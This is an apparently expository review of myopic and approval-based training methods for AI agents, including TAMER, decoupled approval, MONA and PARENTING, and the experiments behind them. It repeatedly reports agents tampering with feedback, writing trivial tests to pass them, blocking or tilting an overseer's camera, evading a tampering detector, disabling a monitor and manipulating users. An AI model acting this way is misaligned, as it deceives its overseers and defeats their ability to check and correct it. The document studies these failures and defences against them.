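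Some restriction on tampering is unavoidable, because no algorithm could learn if the device replaced every rating with the same number. But Uesato and colleagues accept that their restriction is too strong for many real settings. It fails for actions that raise only their own ratings, which they call self-aggrandizing. If leaning added 10 only to ratings of leaning, the average for leaning would be −3 + 10p, compared with 2 for tidying. Decoupled approval would then favour leaning once p was above 0.5. Christiano's hacking example had a similar threshold. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling still protects an agent that rarely takes such actions, but did not prove it.

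Another version used Q-learning, which predicts the rating of each action, and it needed an extra correction. The robot's policy changes as it learns, and during periods when it favours leaning, it usually both leans and asks about leaning. Over a whole run, questions about leaning therefore tend to coincide with inflated ratings, even though the robot draws the action it takes and the action it asks about independently at each step. The correction makes larger updates for actions the robot rarely asks about.

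In a test with two actions, Uesato and colleagues ran each method 100 times from random starting values. The corrected version preferred the right action more than 80 per cent of the time in 98 runs. The uncorrected version did so in 15 runs, and ordinary approval learning in none. They also compared the policy-gradient versions, which use the update above, on 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states and four actions. Decoupled approval earned at least 80 per cent of the overseer's own return in every problem, while ordinary approval learning did so in 35 per cent.

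### Collecting apples with movable ratings

The main experiment used REALab, a simulated 3D world in which all feedback passes through physical objects. Two blocks on the floor store each rating as the distance between them, and the agent can push, carry or throw them. Moving one block corrupts only the next rating, while moving the other corrupts all later ratings.

The agent's task was to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 lay behind a door that the agent could unlock by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ended the episode, so the best plan was to collect the small ones first.

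The overseer was a neural network already trained on the task with rewards no agent could alter. It rated each queried action by how much better it was than the average available action. It did not penalise tampering, because the researchers wanted to know what would happen if an overseer failed to notice it. They counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

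| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard reinforcement learning with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. The ordinary approval agents mostly collected apples, but when they passed close to a block, they picked it up or threw it. They did not seek blocks out, as expected of myopic agents. The decoupled agents generally ignored the blocks.

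The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent is probably a fair estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched this figure, but the Q-learning version did not, perhaps because its correction works less well with neural networks. Without the correction, the Q-learning version tampered in 19 per cent of episodes.

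Most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came from switching to ordinary approval learning, before decoupling was added. The researchers attribute this to the short horizon, but the approval agents also had much better feedback. The standard agent learned from changes in its score, while the approval agents received ratings that already reflected future consequences. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects, but it does isolate the effect of decoupling, because each decoupled agent differs from its ordinary counterpart mainly in which action it asks for feedback on.

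Uesato and colleagues trained most agents only twice, from different random starting points. Tampering rates for the approval agents varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs, so the reductions from 18 to 6 per cent and from 26 to 12 per cent are probably real. Returns varied by up to 1 point, more than the gap between 13.4 and 13.7, so there is little evidence that decoupling improved task performance with policy gradients.

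The result was different in a second task, where agents had to collect some objects and avoid others, and where the researchers trained the overseer to disapprove of tampering. Standard reinforcement learning tampered in 68 per cent of episodes, but ordinary approval learning did so in only 1 per cent, which left decoupling little room to improve. In the apple task, the researchers also penalised the standard agent whenever a trained detector recognised tampering, but this did not solve the problem.

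### What a human overseer would have to do

A simulated overseer, not a person, gave the feedback in these experiments. Training took roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. The simulated overseer also accurately judged each action's long-term value, as TAMER's trainers must. Decoupling makes the overseer's job even harder, because the overseer has to imagine the results of an action that the agent may never take.

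Uesato and colleagues expect real overseers to judge larger actions, such as an instruction to another program, because nobody would want to rate each small movement of a robot. An action that large could include a complete plan for tampering, the case Christiano's commenter had warned about. Asking the overseer about a separate action would therefore matter more.

Another option is to put the grader out of the agent's reach. This works well for computer tasks with automated tests. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering projects, 38 of 2,912 trials across fourteen models included an attempt to exploit the grading. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the grader used its own clean copy of the code. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found exploit rates from 0 to 13.9 per cent among models using software tools. The exploits included tampering and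 shortcuts such as skipping checks, and simple changes to the test environment removed nearly 88 per cent of them.

Separating the grade from the reward also helps when a model grades itself. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small language models to do a task and then score their own answers from 0 to 1. When the model's own score was its reward, it overrated its summaries by about 0.92 on average. When an outside measure set the reward and the training ignored the model's own score, the excess fell to about 0.55. The remaining inflation looks like ordinary overconfidence. This training setup is simpler than decoupled approval because it requires an outside measure that the model can't influence.

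Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, also had the agent receive its reward after choosing an action and before carrying it out, but without a person at every step. The reward is a prediction of how well the action would serve the agent's original goal if the agent refused all changes to that goal, plus a small bonus for accepting them. Hudson proved that, under certain conditions, this myopic agent has no incentive to alter its goal or how its actions are scored.

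Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, which had to pass coding tests while a monitor looked for signs of cheating. Models that knew they could disable the monitor did so in 73 per cent of cases, but in only 1 per cent when their instructions described the modified goal. They still cheated on the tests about 90 per cent of the time. The experiment changed only the models' instructions, so it is not evidence of how training with early rewards would affect them.

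A person's judgement is harder to protect than a file of test code. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes language models trained on feedback from simulated users, some of whom gave high ratings to flattering or harmful answers. The results suggest that training can teach a model to manipulate such users even if they are a very small minority. Decoupling offers less protection here because a user has to read a manipulative answer to rate it, whereas a robot's overseer can rate "lean on the device" without the robot doing it. If reading the answer raises only that answer's rating, then giving the answer is a self-aggrandizing action, and the proof no longer applies.

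## MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Decoupling stops an action from inflating its own rating, but an agent can also mislead its overseer through several steps that each look harmless. In January 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a training method for that case, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). The agent learns from the score of one step at a time, and that score includes the overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later.

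### Reward hacking in one step or several

In single-step reward hacking, an agent takes one undesired action that earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters its user. In multi-step reward hacking, it follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to earn a high return. For example, an agent might write an easy test for itself and then pass it.

Designers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward, which only works if someone can tell that the behaviour is bad. That gets harder as strategies get longer, because early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones. Reinforcement learning also finds strategies that nobody understands. In the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol, its move 37 looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so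 a baffling move that wins is a good move. When the reward only approximates what people want, a baffling strategy with a high score may be brilliant or may exploit a mistake in the reward.

### What the agent maximises

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent chooses action aᵢ in state sᵢ to maximise the expected value of

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …

A MONA agent maximises only

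rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward for the step and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the agent's later prospects. This is the case γ = 0, with foresight built into the reward. The approval may come from people, a reward model or another AI system, and the overseer may take as long as they like over it. But it must not depend on what actually happens after the action.

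The agent can still do better than its overseer. Suppose the overseer in the five-cell column can only choose moves by tossing a coin, but knows accurately how well such play does on average from each cell. From cell 3, going down is worth 0.603 to a coin-tosser and going up 0.153. An agent that picks the higher-valued move in every cell always goes down, which is perfect play. Farquhar and colleagues proved more generally that if the approval is the true value of the next state under some expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as that expert.

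The MONA paper also proves that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states and rewards. The proof uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each event to whatever it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in its training. In ordinary training, the action affects the next state, that state affects the one after it, and so on to the final reward. Every reward counts, so the agent has an incentive to control all the later states and rewards. In MONA, only the current step's reward and approval count, so a chain that leads to a later reward gives the agent no incentive to set up a hack in advance.

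The agent still has an incentive to make its current action look more useful than it is. The theorem also describes what training encourages, which may differ from how a model behaves. The model may have picked up a tendency to hack from somewhere else, or it may take the first step of a hack because that step happens to score well.

Farquhar and colleagues cite Christiano's approval-directed agents as a similar idea, which they formalise and test. They cite no TAMER paper, but they cite COACH, Knox and Stone's 2012 work on discounting, and the later paper on mistaking advantage for reward as research showing that human feedback often contains foresight and that agents can learn from it myopically. Knox also commented on a draft of their paper.

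### Writing the tests and then the code

In the main language-model experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash had to solve short Python problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each giving an input and the correct output, and then wrote a program to pass them. This setup represents work where the overseer cannot independently check the result and relies on the agent to help define success.

A separate, unchanging copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash graded the tests. Each test scored 1 if its input was valid and its expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise. The grades did not depend on how much of the problem the tests covered. The program's score was the share of its own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character of code. The score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the program.

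The researchers trained the model with both methods on 649 problems, using the same rewards, and kept 500 problems for evaluation. They ran each method ten times. Ordinary reinforcement learning achieved higher reward in training, but its programs did worse on high-quality tests that the model never saw.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was hacking heavily. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as both input and expected output. Its program returned the input unchanged. The tests were valid and correct, so they earned full marks, and the program passed all ten. Leaving out the sorting command also saved eight characters, which raised its reward by 0.016. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary agent usually repeated one test and wrote a program that always returned the same value.

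Under MONA, the agent gained nothing in the second step from having written easy tests in the first, but the grader gave it no credit for thorough tests either. The method removed a reason to write bad tests, and the model's existing habits probably explain why it wrote good ones. Both agents tried the hack during training, so MONA's success was not simply due to its agent never finding it.

The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce this hack, but gives little evidence of how often it would do so in practice. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution. They believe this affected learning in subtle ways. In early versions of the task, the model rarely tried to hack, and both methods led to acceptable behaviour.

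### Blocking the camera

The gridworld experiment allowed longer plans. On a 4-by-4 board, the agent has to push one of two boxes into a hole in the corner. A camera at the end of the bottom row monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gains 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move, up to a limit of 50 moves. It can therefore block the camera's view with one box, then push both into the hole and collect 2 points.

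To simulate an overseer with good foresight, the researchers first calculated the best policy for a reward that gave +1 for the first box and −1 for any further box. They then used the value of each state under that policy as the approval. Suppose the policy needs four more moves after a push towards the hole, and nine after a push that blocks the camera. The approvals are 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 and 1 − 0.09 = 0.91, so an agent that looks one step ahead pushes towards the hole. An ordinary agent that can block the camera and deliver both boxes in 15 moves expects a reward of 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, so it blocks the camera.

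Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With a one-step horizon, it didn't learn to hack, and hacking became more common as the horizon grew. They then added random errors to the approval. In the example, an error of a few tenths of a point would outweigh the 0.05 difference, so a one-step agent would often choose badly. A somewhat longer horizon let the agent learn from the real reward for the first box and rely less on the approval. Even with large errors, they could find a horizon long enough for the agent to do the task well but too short for it to learn the hack.

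That range was wider when the hack was more complicated. In a version where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, it could look further ahead without hacking. A designer would not normally know how many steps a hack takes, so they would have to guess low.

The researchers also trained neural networks on the task, averaging ten runs per method. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) gives the final rates from the original researchers' released data and tests a learned approval in place of the calculated one.

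| Training | Training steps | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | about 1 million | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with calculated approval | about 1 million | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, Heath's best run | 1,536 | 0.0% | 11.9% |

In another test from the original paper, MONA training started with an agent that always hacked. The agent unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent trained from scratch. This is good evidence that MONA changes the agent's incentive as well as what it happens to try.

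Heath reran the simpler, tabular version of the experiment but took the neural-network figures from the original data, so the first two rows are not an independent replication. For the learned approval, Heath trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their probabilities as the reward. The best run never hacked, but its agent rarely got one box into the hole, so it had little opportunity to push in two. With so little training, and mostly one run per setting, we can't tell whether learned approval is safe or just too weak to teach anything. The calculated approval avoids this problem only because it came from a policy that already solved the task properly.

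### Approval that depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of producing the approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. Waiting to see how things turn out may improve the approval but make it less safe.

| How the overseer produces the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out |
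| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without watching it continue | A misleading action can still win approval |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task in a simulator and uses the result | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
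| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and uses the result | Hacks that work in the simulator come back |
| Waits for the real outcome | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

The MONA paper suggests that predicting an action's usefulness, the second method in the table, will often be the best choice. In the paper's other language-model experiment, on reviewing loan applications, MONA prevented a multi-step hack. Hacking returned, however, when the approval depended on how a separate, frozen model finished the task. Although an agent trained this way can't coordinate with its own later steps, it can learn to steer the frozen model.

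### Ngo's objection and Shah's reply

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training only moves the far-sighted calculation from the agent to the overseer. To train a capable agent, the overseer has to work out which actions lead to valuable states. If power or resources are useful for the task, the overseer will approve of actions that gain them, and the agent will learn to seek power much as an ordinary agent would.

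Ngo also pointed out that any approval function M can be turned into a reward function with the same best policy:

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest M(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

where s′ is the next state. In the column of cells with γ = 0.9, perfect approval for going down is 0.9 in cell 3 and 1 in cell 4. The formula gives a reward of 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 for the move from cell 3. The run ends after the move from cell 4, so there is nothing to subtract and the reward is 1. These are the rewards the task started with. A far-sighted agent that maximises them goes down, just like a myopic agent that maximises the approvals.

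Myopic training also makes the overseer's job harder. If an agent sends an email, the overseer has to judge immediately whether that was a good idea. In ordinary training, the overseer can give a reward of 0, wait for the reply, and reward or punish the agent then. The agent may still think far ahead under myopic training, because it has to predict what a far-sighted overseer will approve.

Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, accepted that myopic training burdens the overseer and probably doesn't produce short-sighted thinking. But he argued that mistakes in approval are less dangerous than mistakes in reward. A small error in a reward function can make a disastrous plan score highest, whereas a person rating actions would disapprove of the steps that lead to disaster. His example was the racing boat that circled to collect targets, which nobody watching would have approved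 of. Someone also has to predict the long-term effects, and people can't yet trust the agent to do it. Using the formula to convert approvals into rewards makes the agent repeat reasoning the overseer has already done.

Shah also suggested that an overseer could watch a whole run and then approve or disapprove of each action. Ngo replied that this would bring back the incentive for long manipulative plans, because if the agent's actions fool the overseer about the final state, the overseer will approve of every action that led there. MONA's ban on using observed outcomes matches Ngo's position, and the experiment with the frozen model supports it.

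Ngo and Shah ended up disagreeing mainly about whether people can judge actions without estimating their consequences. Ngo doubted that they can when agents invent new strategies. Shah thought the overseer could be more capable than the agent, for example by working with other AI systems, and could then judge in other ways. The test-writing experiment is evidence for Shah's view, because the approval didn't depend on coverage and the MONA agent still wrote better programs. But the problems were easy for people to judge, so the experiment doesn't show whether approval can guide an agent through a task that its overseer doesn't understand.

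### The costs of a short horizon

MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacking. It would not stop a chatbot from flattering people, and in the test-writing task an agent could still write a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. A more capable agent could do more damage in one step, so its steps have to be smaller.

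A MONA agent may also be less capable. It would probably never learn to play AlphaGo's move 37, because the overseer would have seen no reason to approve it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they expected people could detect and correct. They advised better monitoring first, but warned against using a monitor's score as a reward in ordinary long-horizon training. An agent that earns money by sending malicious code, for example, might then learn to compress the code so that a scanner misses it. They thought MONA might be worth using despite its drawbacks, even for weaker systems, if developers could not tolerate a few hidden failures and did not trust their monitor to catch them all.

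## How the two lines of work were connected and what each assumed

Before 2017, TAMER's designers and Christiano both proposed agents that choose each action for the rating it will get, without adding up later ratings. Researchers in the two lines of work don't seem to have cited each other during that time, but by 2025 the MONA researchers were drawing on both.

### The citation record

Knox and Stone's 2009 TAMER paper cites 18 works, on subjects such as Tetris programs, robotic dogs and animal learning. None is about AI safety, and Christiano's proposal came five years later. The COACH preprint, by MacGlashan and colleagues, appeared just over two years after that proposal. Its 24 references are on machine learning, robotics and behavioural psychology, and none is about AI safety either.

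Christiano did not mention TAMER in *Approval directed agents*, where he set out his proposal. In *Efficient feedback*, he suggested training an evaluator to predict human ratings and compared his ideas with existing research on active learning, in which a program chooses which examples people label, and semi-supervised learning, which combines labelled and unlabelled examples. He again left out TAMER, which had used a learned model of human ratings since 2008. Blog posts often have few references, so we can't tell from the omission whether he knew about it.

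The 2017 preference paper brought the two literatures together. Christiano and colleagues cited TAMER and COACH as experiments with real human feedback, but said their own algorithm was closer to those of Akrour's group. They explained why the problem mattered by citing Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, an article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and a 2016 list of AI safety problems that Christiano had helped to write, but they did not cite his posts on approval.

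In 2018, Leike, Krueger and colleagues discussed TAMER and COACH as possible routes to safe agents in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They too cited other work by Christiano but not the approval posts. Two years later, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* cited both TAMER and the approval posts. The table shows which earlier work each paper cites.

| Paper | TAMER | COACH | AI safety writing | Approval posts |
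|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER, 2009 | Earlier paper | Not yet published | No | Not yet written |
| COACH preprint, 2017 | Yes | – | No | No |
| Human preferences, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reward modelling, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Decoupled approval, 2020 | Yes | Deep COACH only | Yes | Yes |
| MONA, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 2020 paper also cites Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar's unrelated algorithm called COACH, but not the paper by MacGlashan and colleagues.

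### Shared people and shared ideas

Citations are an imperfect guide to influence, because researchers can cite work they took little from and use ideas from work they don't cite. The TAMER and COACH papers share no authors with the safety papers of 2017, 2018 and 2020. Shane Legg was an author of all three safety papers. Christiano was the first author of the 2017 paper, and the 2018 and 2020 papers both acknowledge his help. According to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast, Christiano worked on AI alignment at OpenAI after finishing a doctorate in 2017, and eventually ran the company's language model alignment team.

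The 2017 experiments probably grew partly out of Christiano's posts, although the paper doesn't cite them. The evaluator in *Efficient feedback* resembles the 2017 reward model, and both designs include comparisons and a way to ask people about the most informative cases. The 2017 paper also calls the person who compares the clips a "human overseer", the term Christiano had used for Hugh.

However, the experiments did not test approval-directed agents. They kept the human evaluator from the posts, but the 2017 agents added up predicted rewards over multiple steps instead of using the posts' one-step horizon.

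There is better evidence that safety researchers used findings from interactive learning. Leike and colleagues cited Thomaz and Breazeal, and the COACH paper, for the finding that people are generally poor at training agents with numerical rewards, partly because their rewards depend on what the agent already does. They concluded that algorithms should eventually learn how people give feedback. But an algorithm would already need to understand some feedback to learn how to interpret the rest, so they suggested starting with well-established kinds, such as comparisons and demonstrations, and adding others gradually.

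The 2020 paper by Uesato and colleagues is the clearest case of influence from the approval posts. They wrote that they built on Christiano's proposal by working out the incentives mathematically and testing them in experiments. They also credited TAMER with helping to show that approval could work as feedback in practice.

There is no evidence in the record that Christiano took his original proposal from TAMER. A simpler explanation for the resemblance is that both assume a rating already takes an action's later effects into account. Adding later ratings would then count those effects twice, which is a reason to set the discount factor γ to 0. That reason applies whether the goal is to train a Tetris player or to address the risk that a machine seizes control of its ratings.

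### Why safety researchers wanted human feedback

The 2017 team shared Knox and Stone's aim of letting non-experts teach agents tasks that people can recognise but not demonstrate. They also wanted their method to work on large problems with little human time.

Christiano and colleagues began their paper with the risk of reward hacking in tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. They connected this to the broader worry that AI systems' objectives might conflict with human values. They hoped that learning from preferences would eventually let powerful systems serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals".

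OpenAI also gave a more everyday reason, which was that feedback can be a quicker and more intuitive way to specify some goals. Its researchers' hand-written reward for Hopper's backflip multiplied the speed of backward rotation by

1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × motor activity + 0.05 × backward movement

Someone had to decide that these quantities mattered and choose a weight for each, whereas a person comparing two clips only has to recognise the better flip.

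In *Efficient feedback*, Christiano gave two reasons for making human feedback cheaper. He thought that "more interaction tends to be preferable from a control perspective", so lower costs would help the safer methods compete with methods that involve people less. The expense was also already limiting experiments. For example, he wanted to train AI systems to explain their own behaviour. The most useful explanation might depend on the system and differ from anything a person would write, so people would have to rate each system's explanations rather than rely on a fixed collection of human ones.

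He favoured approval-directed agents for a similar practical reason. He hoped that when programmers built simple versions, many of the long-term safety problems would show up as practical difficulties that researchers could work on early.

Other safety researchers saw human feedback as an improvement on fully automatic rewards, such as points for winning a game or predicting the next word. They hoped that using it would encourage AI companies to train systems on what people actually want. They also needed it to work reasonably well before they could test more ambitious methods, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge. Human feedback gave them a realistic baseline for judging whether those methods were better.

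Many of these researchers did not expect human feedback alone to keep very capable systems safe, so the reward hacking in the Atari experiments did little to weaken their reasons for doing the work. Once human feedback worked well enough to train an agent, they could study how it failed.

### Who has to look ahead

Leike and colleagues preferred reward modelling, the general approach behind the 2017 experiments, to TAMER and COACH, mainly because a TAMER or COACH trainer has to work out where each action will lead.

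They thought myopic agents might be less prone to some safety problems, but that the burden on the trainer limits how inventive such an agent can be and leaves the trainer responsible for preventing long-term harm. They suggested using TAMER and COACH for tasks where people can easily tell which actions matter, or as parts of a larger system.

Leike and colleagues write that people who give this kind of feedback need to know how to produce approximately optimal behaviour. They also say that a TAMER or COACH trainer could teach an agent to do a backflip without being able to do one. These statements are compatible if the first is about knowledge and the second about physical skill, since a gymnastics coach may know how a flip should look and still be unable to perform it.

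In proposing reward modelling, Leike and colleagues assume that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They support the second assumption with an analogy from the theory of computation. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take a very long time, but checking a proposed route is quick. They accept that this assumption fails for a yes-or-no question, because someone who doesn't know the answer can't check it either. They expect an explanation to be easier to check than to produce, so asking for one would help.

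The analogy works best when the person can see everything they need to judge, as when someone checks a route. The evaluators who watched a robot hand through one camera could not see the whole scene.

For outcomes that people can't judge alone, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people train AI assistants and then use them to judge a more capable system. If an AI system writes a fantasy novel, for instance, the assistants could summarise the plot, describe how the characters develop and check the grammar. The person would use the same method to train each assistant on its simpler task. This resembles Christiano's plan to give Hugh help, and Leike and colleagues described their scheme as a form of iterated amplification. They left open whether small mistakes by the assistants would lead to larger ones in the systems they help to train.

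### Learning to see further than the trainer

*PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) combined parts of both lines of work. It borrowed clip comparisons from the 2017 preference experiments and, like TAMER, used supervised learning to choose actions directly from feedback. Its agent also stops in unfamiliar surroundings and asks its human "parent" which of two actions to take. The parent can reject both if both are too dangerous.

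The method has no reward model. If the agent's policy gives action a probability 0.3 and action b probability 0.1, the program predicts that the parent will prefer a with probability

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75

and adjusts the policy when the prediction is wrong. There is no learned reward for the agent to add up, which removes one source of reward hacking. But it also makes the agent short-sighted.

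Frye and Feige's remedy, called maturation, is to show the parent longer and longer clips. Suppose the parent of an agent in the five-cell column can only recognise whether a clip ends at the goal. With clips of one move, the agent learns to go down from cell 4. It then makes clips of two moves, choosing the second move with the policy it has just learned. From cell 3, going down first now leads to the goal and going up first doesn't, so the agent learns to go down. It learns what to do in cell 2 from clips of three moves. The parent doesn't need to know which first move leads to the goal.

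In the experiments, a program played the parent. It scored a clip by adding up the rewards during the clip and the value of the final state, then subtracting the value of the first state. It calculated both values by assuming that the parent's own safe policy would take over from that state. This score is another kind of advantage, which compares the agent's behaviour with what the parent would have done.

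Frye and Feige's method solved the safety problems they chose in small gridworlds, and the agents could learn to outperform the parent supervising them. But Frye and Feige assumed that the parent understood the dangers, and they used a program as the parent, which gave perfect feedback. With a real person as the parent, longer clips of the agent's behavior could bring back the multi-step reward hacking that MONA was designed to prevent.

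### The assumptions compared

| Method | What the feedback means | Horizon | Live or considered | Must the person understand the action? | Can the agent affect the rating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | How good the action is, including its later effects | Next rating | Live | Yes, including where it leads | Yes |
| COACH | How much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour | One action, though traces spread feedback to earlier ones | Live | Yes, and also how the agent usually behaves | Yes |
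| Approval-directed agent | The rating the overseer would give after long thought | One action | Considered, but usually only predicted | Yes, with help | Designers can define approval to prevent it, but a version that learns from examples may still find a way |
| Human preferences, 2017 | Which clip contains more reward | The whole run, with γ close to 1 | A few seconds' thought about a recording | Only what happens in the clip | Yes, through what the clip shows |
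| PARENTING | Which action or clip the parent prefers | The length of the clip, which grows | Live for guidance, recorded for comparisons | The dangers and results, but not the strategy | Yes, through what the clip shows |
| Decoupled approval | How good a separately chosen action would be | One action | Either | Yes, even if the agent never takes it | Yes, but equal changes to all ratings cancel out on average |
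| MONA | How useful the step will be later, plus any immediate reward | One step | Considered | Well enough to predict its usefulness | Only by making the current step look better |

Most of these methods require the person to anticipate an action's later effects, which depend on what the agent will do next. Suppose a robot can take a narrow ledge or a longer road. The ledge is worth 10 for a robot that never falls but only 2 for the current robot, which often falls. The road is worth 6 for both. A trainer who assumes perfect behaviour would recommend the ledge, while one who considers how the current robot behaves would recommend the road.

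Uesato and colleagues thought that approval should ideally reflect how the agent currently behaves, because it would then penalise the mistakes that matter most. Their simulated overseer instead rated actions as if the agent would behave almost perfectly afterwards. They expected that people might find it unnatural to keep adjusting their ratings as an agent improved. The dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, which Uesato and colleagues did not cite, suggests that people already make similar adjustments, though perhaps not accurately.

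### Tidying, hiding and tilting the camera

An example shows how much the other assumptions matter. A robot has to clean a room while its overseer watches through a camera. It can tidy up, push the mess under the bed or tilt the camera towards a clean wall. The table gives the overseer's live ratings over five steps and the rating the overseer would give each action after careful thought.

| Action | First live rating | Next four live ratings | Considered rating |
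|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | +2 | 0 each | +2 |
| Hide the mess | +3 | 0 each | −3 |
| Tilt the camera | −1 | +2 each | −3 |

Hiding the mess gets the highest immediate rating because the room looks clean sooner. Tilting the camera annoys the overseer at first, but the ratings go up once the picture shows a clean wall.

A TAMER agent that has learned these ratings hides the mess, because hiding gets the highest rating for the next action, +3. An agent that adds up all five live ratings gets 2 for tidying, 3 for hiding and −1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 for tilting the camera, so it tilts the camera. The 2017 agent would do the same if its reward model had learned the same ratings. An approval-directed agent tidies, because it compares the considered ratings, which are +2 for tidying and −3 for both hiding and tilting.

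For an agent that discounts later ratings, tilting the camera is worth

−1 + 2(γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴)

Tilting the camera is worth more than hiding the mess, which is worth 3, when the discount factor γ is above about 0.74. With Cobot's discount factor of 0.7, tilting is worth 2.55, so the robot hides the mess. It tilts the camera with Sophie's 0.75, which makes tilting worth 3.10.

COACH can learn either to hide or to tilt the camera. Without an eligibility trace, its updates on average favour hiding. With a trace, later ratings can also strengthen the decision to tilt the camera, and the credit for that decision follows the same formula with λ in place of γ. At λ = 0.95 the total credit is 6.05, so COACH can learn to tilt the camera without explicit planning.

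Leike and colleagues distinguish tampering from reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a mistake in what the reward measures. In this example, hiding the mess is gaming and tilting the camera is tampering, and a short horizon prevents only the tampering.

Unlike the 2017 agent, the approval-directed agent uses considered ratings and takes only the next rating into account. The next table separates the effects of these two differences. In its third row, the overseer judges the first action correctly, but the tilted camera misleads them on the four later steps.

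| Ratings | Agent that uses the next rating | Agent that adds up five ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Live | Hides (3) | Tilts the camera (7) |
| Considered and always correct | Tidies (2) | Tidies (2) |
| Considered, but misled after the camera moves | Tidies (2) | Tilts the camera (−3 + 8 = 5) |
| Considered, but wrong about hiding | Hides (3) | Hides (3) |

If the overseer always judges correctly, both agents tidy, and the short horizon adds nothing. The short horizon helps when an early action can corrupt later judgements, but not when the overseer misjudges the action being rated, as in the last row, where the considered rating for hiding the mess is also +3 and both agents hide it.

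The approval-directed agent's good behaviour depended on the overseer being able to tell a tidy room from one where the mess was hidden. Decoupled approval would not correct an overseer who confused the two, because Uesato and colleagues assume that the overseer's true ratings are accurate.

### How good the overseer has to be

The agent may not know whether the overseer would notice the mess under the bed. Suppose the overseer would miss it with probability q and rate the room +3, and would otherwise find it and give −3. The expected rating for hiding is

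3q − 3(1 − q) = 6q − 3

which is higher than the +2 for tidying only if q is above 5/6. A harsher penalty raises the threshold. If the overseer gave −27 whenever they found hidden mess, the agent would hide it only if the chance of missing it were above 29/30.

An agent that is asked to tidy a room but could hide the mess instead illustrates Carey's objection to approval-directed agents. If there is only one hiding place, the overseer could be careless quite often and still get a tidy room. But a more capable agent might consider hundreds of hiding places and choose the one the overseer is most likely to miss. The overseer's worst blind spot then matters more than their average performance.

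Uesato and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a neural network to detect tampering. In a first test, the detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent it had not seen in training. They then trained a new agent with a penalty for suspected tampering, and ended an episode whenever the detector put the probability of tampering above 50 per cent. The new agent learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks that stored its ratings, moving each a little at a time. It tampered in 84 per cent of episodes, and in 46 per cent it did so without setting off the detector.

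That agent had a long horizon and the detector was a fixed program, so we can't infer from the result how an approval-directed agent would behave with a person who learns from mistakes. The result shows that an evaluator can be almost perfect on familiar behaviour and still fail on behaviour an agent has learned under its supervision.

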